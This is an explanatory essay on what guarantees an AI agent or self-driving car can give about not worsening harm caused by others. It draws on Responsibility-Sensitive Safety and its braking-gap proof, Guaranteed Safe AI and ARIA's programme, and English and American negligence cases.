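# Can an AI agent be guaranteed never to worsen outcomes caused by others?

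## What a guarantee of never making things worse would have to say

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses actions and carries them out. It may steer a car, tell a pilot to climb, or send emails and edit files for its user. It works among people and other machines whose behaviour it neither controls nor knows in advance. Some of them cause harm, such as a driver who swerves without looking or a stranger who plants false instructions on a web page. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers have tried to work out what anyone can guarantee about such an agent. The strongest guarantee is that nobody will come to harm while the agent is at work. A weaker one is that the agent will never make matters worse than they would have been anyway. Most of the difficulty with the weaker guarantee lies in defining "worse" and "anyway".

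### The boxed-in car

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, shows why a car cannot be guaranteed never to be in an accident. It calls an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any later time. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with other cars in front, behind and on both sides, has no such action available. If a neighbouring car swerves into it, it cannot escape, and braking, accelerating or holding its speed beforehand does not remove that risk. Its designers cannot forbid it to get into this position either, because every highway with more than two lanes produces it sooner or later, and a car that obeyed the ban could not use those roads.

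"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" instead proposes a guarantee that the car will never be part of the cause of a crash, though it may be in one, and that it will drive cautiously enough to allow for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. The paper's mathematical model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, takes its idea of fault from the duty of care in negligence law.

A promise not to add to harm, unlike a promise that no harm will happen, needs a baseline for comparison. Suppose a neighbouring car swerves and hits an automated car. The crash would not have happened if the automated car had stayed in its garage, but it would have happened if a careful human had been driving it. The automated car therefore made things worse compared with the first alternative, but not the second.

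### What the promise has to specify

Anyone who makes the promise therefore has to name a baseline to compare the outcome with. A popular choice is "the agent does nothing", but doing nothing is harmless for a parked car and dangerous for one already at motorway speed. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody can safely switch off a self-driving car's controller while the car is in use. Any baseline also involves a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened had something been different. Formal definitions of harm try to make such statements exact, but the facts are hard to establish when other people are involved. For example, a nearby driver may have swerved only because the automated car was driving oddly slowly.

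The guarantee must also specify which behaviours it assumes other actors might show. If designers include every physically possible manoeuvre, the boxed-in car has no acceptable action and only the parked car meets the guarantee. Including only courteous driving makes the proof easy but leaves rude drivers uncovered. Human drivers assume something in between without thinking about it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that a driver who had to allow for the worst case from everybody else could not drive at all.

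There also has to be some way of checking that the promise holds. The obvious method is test driving, but it would take too many hours. Human driving causes about one death per million hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer, which means one death per billion hours. Testing that claim on the road would take about a billion hours, or thirty billion miles at thirty miles an hour, and testers would have to start again after changing even a single line of the planning software. Even then the evidence would be weak, because a car that has an accident once in every *N* hours on average will still get through an *N*-hour test without one at least 13 per cent of the time.

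Evidence from a long test drive also assumes that other people's behavior will stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine a car that has covered a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. This record supports a failure rate below one in a million miles only while other drivers keep behaving as they did during the test. If they get used to automated cars and start driving more aggressively around them, the figure may no longer hold, even though the car has not changed.

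### One hundred encounters

People mean at least three things by a guarantee, and an agent can satisfy one while failing another. A case-by-case guarantee means that no single outcome is worse than its baseline. A guarantee in expectation means that outcomes are no worse than the baseline on average, under stated probabilities. A no-fault guarantee means that the agent never breaks the rules that assign responsibility, whether or not someone gets hurt.

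To see how they differ, suppose engineers can run each of 100 risky encounters twice, once with the agent and once without.

| | Harm with the agent | No harm with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm without the agent** | 5 | 5 (prevented) |
| **No harm without the agent** | 1 (induced) | 89 |

Without the agent, 10 encounters end in harm. With it, 6 do, because it prevents 5 of the original 10 harms and induces 1 that would not otherwise have happened.

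The guarantee in expectation still holds if these encounters are typical of what the agent will meet and the harms are about equally serious, because harm fell from 10 per cent to 6 per cent. If the five prevented harms were dented bumpers and the induced one was a death, the average outcome might well be worse. The case-by-case guarantee has failed, however many harms were prevented, because the person hurt in the induced case would have been fine without the agent.

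The table does not show whether the agent met the no-fault guarantee. Judging that requires the rules and a record of what the agent did in all 100 encounters, not only the induced case. In the induced case, the agent may have followed every rule while someone else broke them. In the five encounters that ended in harm either way, it may have failed to brake when the rules required it. Some of the 94 harmless encounters may also contain breaches, such as following too closely behind a car that happened not to stop.

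In practice nobody gets the full table. Road statistics from before and after the agent arrives would give only the two totals, 10 and 6, which fit seven different combinations of prevented and induced harms. The agent might have prevented 4 harms and induced none, or prevented 5 and induced 1, and so on up to preventing all 10 and injuring 6 people who had been in no danger. A fall in total harm is therefore no evidence that a case-by-case promise held. Finding the induced harms requires comparing each encounter with and without the agent, so aviation engineers replay encounters in simulation and separately count the collisions that a warning system causes.

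### If others stay within A, then B holds

Stated in full, all three promises are conditional. Computer scientists call this pattern assume-guarantee. If the surroundings stay within an assumed set of behaviours A, then the system has property B. B might be "no induced harm in any encounter", "no more harm on average" or "no broken rule".

Braking is the simplest case. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car will not hit the car ahead if it keeps a certain distance and responds in a certain way when the gap becomes too short, provided that the car ahead does not reverse or brake harder than an assumed maximum. If the car ahead brakes harder, the proof no longer applies and there may be a crash. The car behind cannot know how hard the other car is able to brake. Its designers can raise the assumed maximum to be safer, but this increases the required gap. With no maximum, the car must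 treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and normal traffic becomes impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that regulators should set the maximum, since it determines what each driver may assume about the others.

When a driver breaks the assumption, the conditional statement is still true but no longer applies, so it offers the people in the cars no protection. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that no accidents occur if all road users keep to the assumptions and respond properly, because each one's conduct then satisfies what the others were assuming. This result does not extend to mixed traffic, where some road users may not do so.

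### Guaranteed Safe AI

In May 2024 Dalrymple and sixteen colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed building AI systems in general around promises of this form, an approach they named Guaranteed Safe AI. It has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification *relative to the world model*. No output reaches the world until the verifier has approved it.

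The world model must account for how other actors behave, but the authors doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and open to inspection, since such a model would itself amount to a general artificial intelligence. They suggest that the model instead list the things each person might do, without assigning probabilities, and that the verifier check the specification against every combination. Such a proof can support a case-by-case guarantee, but only within the listed set of actions. Where the model does use probabilities, as the authors expect for much of driving, the proof gives a bound on the likelihood of harm that is only as reliable as those probabilities.

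The risk from errors in the model also grows over time. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification over *n* steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand, and 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million. They therefore propose a monitor that watches for signs that the assumptions have failed and hands over to a backup system, which keeps a smaller set of safety rules under weaker assumptions. This helps when there is time and room to react, but the boxed-in car would have nowhere to go even if a monitor detected that the neighbour had left the assumed set.

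In the safety specification, other actors are both people the agent might harm and people who might be to blame. A self-driving car's specification would combine rules of lawful driving with a requirement not to cause physical harm to others. The driving rules belong to a no-fault guarantee, while the harm requirement needs a definition of harm and usually a baseline to compare against.

The verifier has to check the system against what other actors might do. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Ordinary tests, which sample a few of the things others might do, rank near the bottom. Automated tools that search for inputs on which the system fails rank in the middle. Dalrymple and colleagues accept only the top three levels as a source of strong guarantees. At those levels, the verifier can measure how much it has left unchecked, put a sound upper bound on the probability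 of failure, or support such a bound with a proof short enough for a person to follow. They think testing is likely to be inadequate against deliberate attackers, who may be better than the testers at finding the dangerous input.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no finite formal verifier, however much computing power it has, can certify every case that complies with a policy if cases can be arbitrarily complex. The certificates a verifier does issue can all be correct, but it will withhold approval from some harmless actions. An agent that waits for approval will therefore sometimes do nothing when a careful human would have helped.

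An obvious objection to the scheme is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit, which seems right. They add that if an AI can reliably carry out dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. This is less convincing when the danger comes from other people, because an agent can add to a stranger's recklessness in ways no one could have foreseen.

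### What became of the programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and will end in late 2027. The plan was to use AI under quantitative guarantees in areas like energy networks and clinical trials, and so persuade the world that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

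ARIA has since dropped much of that plan. In November 2025 it stopped an £18 million strand meant to develop specialised AI for the purpose. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would soon have many of the needed abilities anyway. The agency then dropped a planned funding call for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. Its stated reason, in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, was that rapid progress had disproved the hope that dangerous AI might not become openly available. The new director, Nora Ammann, relaunched the programme in May 2026 with a thesis also titled *Safeguarded AI*, which adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

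The proofs also have a new subject. In a 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple described treating an AI like uranium instead of trying to prove it safe. The AI stays in a containment vessel and produces a piece of software together with a proof, and only the software is deployed. The current call for proposals, on a later version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, is for security software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". A threat model lists what an attacker can and cannot do, so it is a set of assumed behaviours. Such a list is far easier to write for a firewall than for a motorway, but it can still be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the underlying hardware.

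Work on agents among people continues on a smaller scale. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists an active Oxford project on the formal certification of AI agents in the world. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on agents built from language models, found no method that was sound, complete, scalable, faithful to the meaning of the task and useful all at once. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, also class safety practice for multi-agent systems as ongoing research.

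Ammann keeps the comparison with a baseline. One example specification in the new thesis limits the probability of a harmful outcome "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". Ammann also expects AI to do most of the work of finding proofs, leaving people to examine the specifications and the assumptions around them. For an agent among strangers, people would have to check whether the list of what the strangers might do is missing anything.

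## Making matters worse in negligence law: the Tindall case

Courts had to decide what counts as making things worse long before automated cars existed. Negligence is the civil wrong of carelessly harming someone to whom one owes a duty of care, and the injured person can sue for compensation. The UK Supreme Court considered when someone has made things worse in a recent English negligence case, *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024). The police officers in that case were in much the same position as an AI agent among strangers. They came to a danger they had not created, did not know what the other people there were planning, and left.

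### Black ice on the A413

At about half past four on the morning of 4 March 2014, Martin Kendall's car slid on black ice on the A413, in the south of England, and rolled into a ditch. Kendall was in pain but not seriously hurt. He had spent ten years gritting roads and could see that the ice was a danger to other drivers, so he waved at a van and other traffic to get them to stop or slow down. Then he rang the police and told the call handler about the ice. He was on the phone for 13 minutes and did not wave at anyone during the call.

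Two officers arrived at 5.03 and a third at 5.06. All three knew about the ice, and one of the fire crew remarked that another car would surely crash there. The officers put out a single "police slow" sign, swept up the debris and asked for a gritter without saying that it was urgent. An ambulance took Kendall away. At 5.26 the officers left, taking the sign with them and leaving the ice as it was. About twenty minutes later Carl Bird, driving in the opposite direction to Kendall, skidded on the same patch and hit Malcolm Tindall's car head-on, and both men died.

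Tindall's widow, Valerie Tindall, sued the chief constable. Her lawyers argued that Kendall would have gone on warning drivers if the police had never come. While the officers were there, their flashing lights and their sign gave some warning instead. Once they left, drivers had neither the police nor Kendall to warn them, so the road was more dangerous than if the police had stayed away.

The chief constable asked the courts to dismiss the claim without a trial, so the judges had to assume the claimant's allegations were true. The first judge refused, but the Court of Appeal dismissed the claim, and the five Supreme Court justices unanimously upheld that result for a different reason. The justices nevertheless called the officers' inaction "a serious dereliction of their public duty", and a disciplinary tribunal had found all three officers guilty of misconduct.

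### Compared with never having come

English law distinguishes between making matters worse and failing to confer a benefit. People often owe others a duty of care not to make them worse off, but they generally owe no such duty to help, even if helping is their job. The same rule applies to police forces and private citizens. Moral philosophers make a similar distinction between doing harm and allowing it.

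The distinction needs a baseline. Following earlier cases, the UK Supreme Court used what would have happened if the defendant had never begun the activity.

| Case | What the defendant did | Compared with never getting involved |
|---|---|---|
| East Suffolk (1941) | Let a flood last 178 days when competent repairs would have taken 14 | No worse: not liable |
| Hampshire fire (1997) | Turned off a sprinkler system, after which the fire destroyed the premises | Worse: liable |
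| London fire (1997) | Left without inspecting neighbouring premises, which later burned | No worse: not liable |
| Gorringe (2004) | Did not repaint a "slow" warning that had disappeared from the road | No worse: not liable |
| Robinson (2018) | Knocked over a 76-year-old passer-by while arresting a suspect | Worse: liable |

The repair crew in East Suffolk did not make the landowners worse off, because the water would have stayed at least as long with no crew at all. The result still looks harsh, since a competent crew would have ended the flooding 164 days sooner.

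This baseline also works for moving cars, for which "doing nothing" is dangerous. A driver who parks without applying the handbrake has, on a narrow view, only failed to act. The justices looked at the whole activity of driving and asked whether the damage would have happened if the driver had not been driving. By the same reasoning, the baseline for an automated car at motorway speed is that it never made the journey, so its maker cannot excuse a failure to brake by calling it an omission.

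The garage standard is severe, though, because a car fails it even when another driver swerves into it. If making matters worse were enough for liability, drivers would have to pay for nearly every crash they were in. The law therefore sets other conditions too, and Valerie Tindall's claim failed on one of them.

### Putting off a rescuer

Her main argument relied on what the textbook writers Nicholas McBride and Roderick Bagshaw call the interference principle. If A knows, or ought to know, that B needs help to avoid some harm, and that A has done something to put off or prevent someone else from helping, then A must take reasonable steps to give B the help needed. No English court had clearly applied this principle before, and the UK Supreme Court's summary calls its acceptance an important development.

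The justices reasoned from the Hampshire fire, where turning off the sprinklers removed something that was protecting the building. They saw no material difference between removing a thing and removing a person. They also held that a 1997 case had been wrongly decided. The coastguard had allegedly sent a Royal Navy helicopter to the wrong area during a search for a group of canoeists, and four children from the group later died. The judge had thought it nonsensical to hold the coastguard liable for misdirecting the navy's helicopter when it would not be liable for misdirecting its own. The justices answered that the navy was a separate body with its own legal duties, so the coastguard had arguably stopped someone else from helping.

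They also rejected two of the chief constable's defences. The first was that no officer had told Kendall to stop warning people, but they said anyone in his position would expect the police to take over. The second was that the officers had done nothing careless before he left, but they asked whether the visit as a whole had created a danger.

The claim failed because the police neither knew nor ought to have known that Kendall was protecting anyone. He never mentions waving at traffic in the transcript of his call. The court assumed, as the claim alleged, that he had told the call handler about trying to flag down a van, but an injured man at the roadside might well do that to get help for himself. Most of the conversation was about his injuries and his safety. To the officers he was "a victim, not a rescuer". The justices said that even if the officers had pressed him to get into the ambulance,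 they would have owed other drivers no duty for that reason.

If Kendall had told one of the officers that he had been warning traffic and meant to carry on, the claim might well have gone to trial, even though the ice, the officers' departure and the two deaths would have been the same. In 39 Essex Chambers' *Case Summary* (2024), barristers advise claimants to gather evidence on this point early because they expect the main dispute in such cases to be over what the defendant ought to have known.

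### Making matters worse without knowing it

*Unforeseeably Making Matters Worse*, an academic note on the judgment, objects that the court did not separate whether the police made drivers worse off from whether they could have foreseen it. Lawyers distinguish a notional duty, which covers a general type of conduct, from a factual duty, which a particular defendant owes on the facts of the case. According to the note, whether the police made matters worse should decide whether they had a notional duty, and foreseeability should decide only whether they had a factual one.

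Parts of the judgment fit that view. The justices accepted that the arrival of the police caused Kendall to stop, and they described the missing knowledge as a factual gap. But they also adopted McBride and Bagshaw's wording, which makes knowledge part of the interference principle, and then called interference a way of making matters worse. A reader could conclude that people who interfere unknowingly have not made anything worse, which is plainly false. The note warns that courts might start to treat a more foreseeable harm as a greater worsening. It prefers a formulation by two other academics, Stelios Tofaris and Sandy Steel, in which interference depends only on whether A has prevented someone from protecting B, and foresight is considered later.

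In the court's defence, the passage that introduces the knowledge requirement makes it a condition of owing a duty, and nobody can take care to avoid an effect they cannot anticipate. The note also concedes that the confusion did not change the result, so its criticism, which seems fair, is of the drafting.

A case-by-case guarantee concerns only the first of these two questions. If Kendall's warnings would have saved Tindall, his death was an induced harm and the guarantee failed, whatever the police knew. No court decided whether the warnings would have saved him. For that, Kendall would have had to keep waving in the dark, in pain, for at least another forty minutes, and Bird would have had to take notice. A no-fault guarantee based on negligence law would have held even if the warnings would have saved him.

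### Which acts of others count

Foreseeability has the same function in negligence as the list of assumed behaviours in an engineer's proof. It separates the conduct a defendant must allow for from the conduct they may ignore. The engineer writes the list in advance, whereas a judge decides after the injury, by asking what a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have expected. In Robinson, a suspected drug dealer's resistance did not excuse the officers arresting him in a shopping street, because they should have expected him to struggle and knock into people nearby.

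Sometimes the defendant argues that another person's later act, which lawyers call an intervening act, broke the chain of causation between the carelessness and the injury. The argument is weak if the defendant should have guarded against that very act. In 1970 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled on a case in which seven young offenders had escaped at night from a training exercise on an island and damaged a yacht. It held that the prison authority owed the yacht's owner a duty of care because its officers had been in control of the boys. In Michael, a 2015 case, a woman rang the police to say that her former partner was coming back to kill her. A call handler gave the call too low a priority, and the man killed her before the police arrived. Unlike the prison officers, the police had no control over the person who did the harm. They owed her no duty in negligence because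 they had not created the danger and had promised only to pass the call on.

A rescuer's liability can depend on what they promised. A fire brigade that gets lost on the way to a fire is not liable, nor is a clumsy rescuer who fails to save a man who would have drowned anyway. But in Kent v Griffiths, an ambulance service had to pay damages after its call handlers twice said an ambulance would arrive within minutes. It took forty minutes, and the patient, who could otherwise have gone to hospital by car, suffered brain damage. An AI agent that tells its user "I'll deal with it" may expose its operator to similar liability.

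The interference principle could also apply to such agents. Suppose a company runs an agent that sends flood warnings to a valley, and the volunteer who used to watch the river stops. If the agent then misses a flood, the residents are worse off than if the company had never started. Whether the company owed them a duty would depend on what it knew, or ought to have known, about the volunteer. If the volunteer had sent the agent a message that no employee read, a court might have to decide whether the company counts as knowing its contents.

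Finally, a defendant who could foresee the harm is liable only if they failed to take reasonable care. On one common account, reasonable care depends on weighing the likelihood and gravity of the harm against the burden of preventing it. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of a million-pound injury has an expected cost of £100, which justifies a £50 precaution but, on a strict calculation, not a £500 one. Courts are rarely this precise, but on this approach a careful designer knowingly leaves some risks in place, and one of them will eventually injure somebody.

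### Injuries that a design adds to someone else's crash

American courts use a different baseline for carmakers. In February 1964 Erling Larsen was driving a Chevrolet Corvair in Michigan when a head-on collision drove the steering mechanism into his head. The steering shaft was a single solid piece that ran from just in front of the front tyres to the driver. Larsen blamed the design only for injuries that he would otherwise have escaped or suffered less severely, not for the crash itself. General Motors replied that it had no duty to make a car safe in a collision, because cars are not intended for collisions. Another federal appeals court had accepted that argument two years before Larsen's appeal was decided, and left the matter to legislators.

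In *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968), the Eighth Circuit rejected the argument and sent the case back to the trial court. The judges noted that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars were at some time in an accident that injured or killed someone. A manufacturer that knows this must take reasonable care to limit the injuries, whoever causes the crash. But it pays only for the harm "over and above" what the same crash would probably have caused without the defect. If the collision alone would have broken Larsen's arm, and the shaft also fractured his skull, General Motors would pay only for the skull fracture.

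This became known as the enhanced-injury doctrine. It compares the injuries that occurred with those that a better design would have left in the same crash, with the same mistake by the other driver. The maker is therefore not liable for all the harm that would have been avoided if the car had not been driven. The doctrine would suit a 2023 crash in San Francisco in which a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi. It is difficult to prove what injuries the better design would have left. General Motors raised this objection, and the judges answered that juries routinely divide up damage in other cases.

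### The careful and competent driver

The British Parliament has chosen two more baselines for automated cars. Section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles that aims to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and road safety in Great Britain better than it would be without them. The second aim resembles a guarantee in expectation for the whole country. Section 1 defines driving "legally" as driving with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, so the Act does not demand perfect obedience to traffic law.

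Ministers cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until both Houses of Parliament have approved the statement. The Department for Transport published a draft in June 2026 in *Automated vehicles* (2026). Its ten principles include obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and behaving predictably. The draft sets a standard of safety "equivalent to" that of careful and competent drivers, although the Act allows a higher one. The department argues that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that a draft United Nations regulation uses the same standard as the draft statement. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this standard too low for machines. Another feared that overcautious automated cars would provoke people to drive more aggressively.

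The draft sets no numerical safety target, because British trials are too small to show whether a vehicle meets one. Assessors will instead look at how a vehicle behaves, and the department expects careful behaviour to make roads safer. Its best evidence comes from the American robotaxi company Waymo, which reported 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles. As the department acknowledges, this suggests that the cars are safer than the average driver, which is a lower standard than a careful driver, and the figures come from a single company abroad. The department also says that expecting no collisions at all would be unrealistic. Under one principle, vehicles should avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to a particular group of road users. This protects cyclists as a group from being put at greater risk to make motorists safer, but it does not protect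 any individual cyclist.

The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) said comments would close on 9 September and expected the final statement to go before Parliament in 2027.

### Reasonable care for AI agents

No comparable statute covers AI agents in general, so lawyers are working from existing rules. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group chaired by a senior judge, issued a non-binding statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the group thinks a developer or deployer would very likely be liable for harm that an AI causes when acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The group thinks liability is unlikely when a bad actor misuses the AI, unless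 the system was obviously dangerous or the defendant could and should have stopped the misuse. Both views seem to apply when a stranger plants instructions on a web page for an agent to find, since the agent acts autonomously and the stranger misuses it.

In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) expects developers sued in the United States to argue that nobody could have foreseen what their agent did. Abungu argues that agents are opaque partly because developers put accuracy and efficiency ahead of predictability. Courts should therefore relax the foreseeability requirement in favour of people injured by autonomous agents, in Abungu's view, most urgently when deciding whether a duty exists. Valerie Tindall lost at that stage. The proposal would help more injured people win, but it would also leave developers less sure which behaviour they must plan for.

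A statistical test would avoid the question of what anyone foresaw. *Reasonable AI* (Diamantis, 2025) proposes calling an algorithm negligent if its injury rate is higher than the combined rate for humans and AI doing the same thing. Suppose humans drive 900 million miles with one injury per million, and automated cars drive 100 million at half that rate. The combined rate is 0.95 injuries per million miles, so a new system with a rate of 0.9 passes. Once automated cars drive half of all the miles, the combined rate falls to 0.75 and the same system fails. The test's main attraction is that the standard tightens as the technology improves. But the test uses averages, so a system with a good record could pass even after an injury that any careful driver would have avoided.

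Both proposals would change who wins compensation, but neither would make a developer promise that its agent will leave nobody worse off. Negligence law requires reasonable care, and the *Larsen* judges said that manufacturers "are not insurers". If an agent's makers and operators took reasonable care, someone injured by the agent has no claim in negligence, even if the injury would not have happened without it. That person may still have a claim under product liability rules, some of which apply regardless of fault.

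## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: a proof that a car will not cause a crash

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, is an attempt to write negligence law's duty of care as formulas that a car's computer can check while driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted formulas that agree with how people already judge fault, let a car drive briskly enough for ordinary traffic, and let engineers prove that a given car obeys them.

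RSS allows a car to make other drivers brake, as long as it leaves them room to do so. A stricter rule, based on a very literal reading of "never make things worse", would forbid the car from affecting anyone else. It could then change lanes only into a gap so large that the drivers behind could carry on exactly as before. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this rule as overcautious, because in most societies such a car would block traffic.

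The model starts from five rules:

1. Do not run into anyone from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something others give you, even when the law says it is yours.
4. Take care where you cannot see far.
5. Prevent any accident you are able to prevent, unless doing so would bring about a different one.

Any driving instructor would agree with these rules, but nobody could program a car from them without the mathematical definitions behind them. The first rule has the simplest definitions, and most of the others reuse its method.

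### How much room to leave

Suppose one car follows another along a single lane and neither ever reverses. The rear car must be able to stop in time if the car ahead suddenly brakes. RSS sets the minimum gap at

*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*)

or at zero if the result is negative. The symbols stand for:

- *d*: the gap from the front of the rear car to the back of the car ahead
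- *v* and *u*: the speeds of the rear car and of the car ahead
- ρ (rho): the rear car's response time
- *a*: the hardest the rear car might accelerate during that time
- *b*: the weakest braking the rear car may use afterwards
- *B*: the hardest braking it allows for in the car ahead

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, on the pessimistic assumption that it is speeding up. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last term subtracts the distance the car ahead travels while stopping.

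Let both cars drive at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a response time of 1 second, *a* = 3 m/s², *b* = 4 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 31.5 m before it reacts and is then doing 33 m/s, from which it needs another 136 m to stop. The car ahead stops in 56 m. The minimum gap is therefore about 111 m. Changing one or two of the assumptions moves it a long way:

| Assumptions | Minimum gap at 30 m/s |
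|---|---|
| As above | 111 m |
| Rear car does not speed up during its response time | 86 m |
| Response time 0.3 s, acceleration at most 2 m/s² | 70 m |
| Response time 1.5 s | 141 m |
| Car ahead may brake at 10 m/s² | 123 m |
| Car ahead may stop instantly | 168 m |

The second row matches a formula for German road law, which requires drivers to keep far enough back to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025), which describes a system for checking a language model's driving decisions, uses that formula. The formula has the same structure as the RSS one but leaves out the burst of acceleration. The third row uses sample values that *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) takes from earlier work. These values seem closer to what a computer-driven car could manage.

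Even 70 m is more than many drivers leave. The two-second rule, which Mobileye gives as the human equivalent, comes to 60 m at this speed, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that motorway drivers commonly keep much less than 45 m. If a car leaves 111 m in heavy traffic, other drivers will move into the gap.

### The proper response and the proof

The situation counts as dangerous once the gap falls below the minimum. The rear car must then make a "proper response". During its response time it may do anything except accelerate harder than *a*. After that it must brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it is stopped in a dangerous situation, it must not start moving. The car ahead's only duty is not to brake harder than *B*.

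The proof that a car following these rules never hits the one ahead is an induction, an argument that shows a claim holds at the start and then carries it from each stage to the next:

1. Begin with the rear car parked. It has hit nobody from behind. It may not set off in a dangerous situation, so the gap is safe when it first moves.
2. From any safe moment, look for the next moment at which the gap becomes too short. If there is none, there will be no crash, since the gap must become too short before it can vanish.
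3. If there is one, the proper response begins then, with the gap only just at its minimum. That minimum is by definition enough for this response to work against braking of up to *B*, so the cars do not touch while the response lasts.
4. The response ends with a safe gap or with the rear car at a standstill. A stationary car hits nobody ahead of it, and it may move off only when the gap is safe. Both endings lead to a new safe moment, and the argument goes back to step 2.

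The formula compares only where the two cars stop, so step 3 also needs some algebra to show that they cannot touch earlier. If the cars reach the same speed while both are braking, the car ahead is slower from then on because it brakes harder, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end. Hasuo works through the cases and points out that this argument requires *b* to be smaller than *B*.

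That condition could fail in practice. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a larger *b* for robotic cars, which brake better than people do. For example, a robotic car that can brake at 8 m/s² might be travelling at 30 m/s behind a lorry that is travelling at 27 m/s and can brake at only 6 m/s². If the car responds instantly, the formula gives a minimum gap of zero. But if both brake as hard as they can, the car gains 2.25 m on the lorry before their speeds match, so it would hit a lorry two metres ahead.

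If the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, with the same 111 m gap, it stops in 45 m. The rear car then has 156 m in which to stop, but it needs 168 m if it does only the least that RSS requires, and it hits the stationary car at about 9.5 m/s (34 km/h). But a rear car that held its speed during the response time would stop with 14 m to spare. The formula has this safety margin only because a real car will usually do better than the worst that the rules allow.

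RSS does not require the 168 m gap that would cover an instant stop by the car ahead. Hasuo explains why with the example of a comet that strikes that car and stops it dead. If the follower then crashes, nobody would hold it responsible. RSS also leaves out more ordinary causes of a very sudden stop, such as a lorry running into a bridge support.

Hand-written proofs also need checking. In *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018) restated the straight-road rules precisely enough for a theorem prover, software that checks proofs, and in the process found a couple of inconsistencies in the original definitions. They knew of no automatic verification tool for such systems that could even express the relevant properties. One of their five challenge problems concerns roads where some cars ignore the rules. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later used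 RSS as a case study in formal verification and testing.

Hasuo distinguishes two claims in "will not cause a crash." The first is that the proper response avoids a collision if everyone else behaves responsibly. The second is that the car itself follows the five rules while responding. Hasuo proves the first for the single-lane case. A no-fault guarantee needs the second, but the argument for it is informal because nobody has given the five rules an exact general definition.

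### Neighbouring lanes and junctions

Cars collide only when they are close both lengthwise and sideways. RSS therefore also sets a minimum sideways gap, and it counts a situation as dangerous only when both gaps are too short. The gap that became too short last determines which car has to act. If two cars are driving side by side and one drifts toward the other, the sideways gap was the last to become too short, so the drifting car must stop drifting. If they were already in the same lane, the lengthwise gap was last, so the rear car must brake.

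RSS needs rules of priority at junctions, but a driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the middle of the junction if there is room to stop. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, which applies the rules to a list of common crash types from the American road safety regulator, acknowledges that RSS may therefore put all the blame on the driver with priority and none on the one who failed to give way, though most people would blame both. Mobileye argues that RSS should never excuse an automated car that people would blame, and that a rule that errs against the driver with priority meets this requirement. That is reasonable for designing a car, but less so for deciding who should compensate the person who was hit.

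### Rule 5: avoiding other people's accidents

Under the rules so far, each driver has duties and relies on the others to fulfil theirs. Rule 5 adds a duty for when another driver fails to do so. If the situation is dangerous, the other driver has not made the proper response, and the car has a "legal evasive manoeuvre" available, the car must carry out such a manoeuvre on top of its ordinary duties.

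An evasive manoeuvre is a planned path over a fixed time that avoids the collision and ends with the danger over. Whether a path achieves this depends on what the offending car does next. To predict this without guessing the driver's intentions, RSS makes the deliberately crude assumption that the car will keep its present acceleration. It therefore predicts that a braking car will brake to a standstill and stay there, and that a car drifting sideways at a steady rate will keep drifting.

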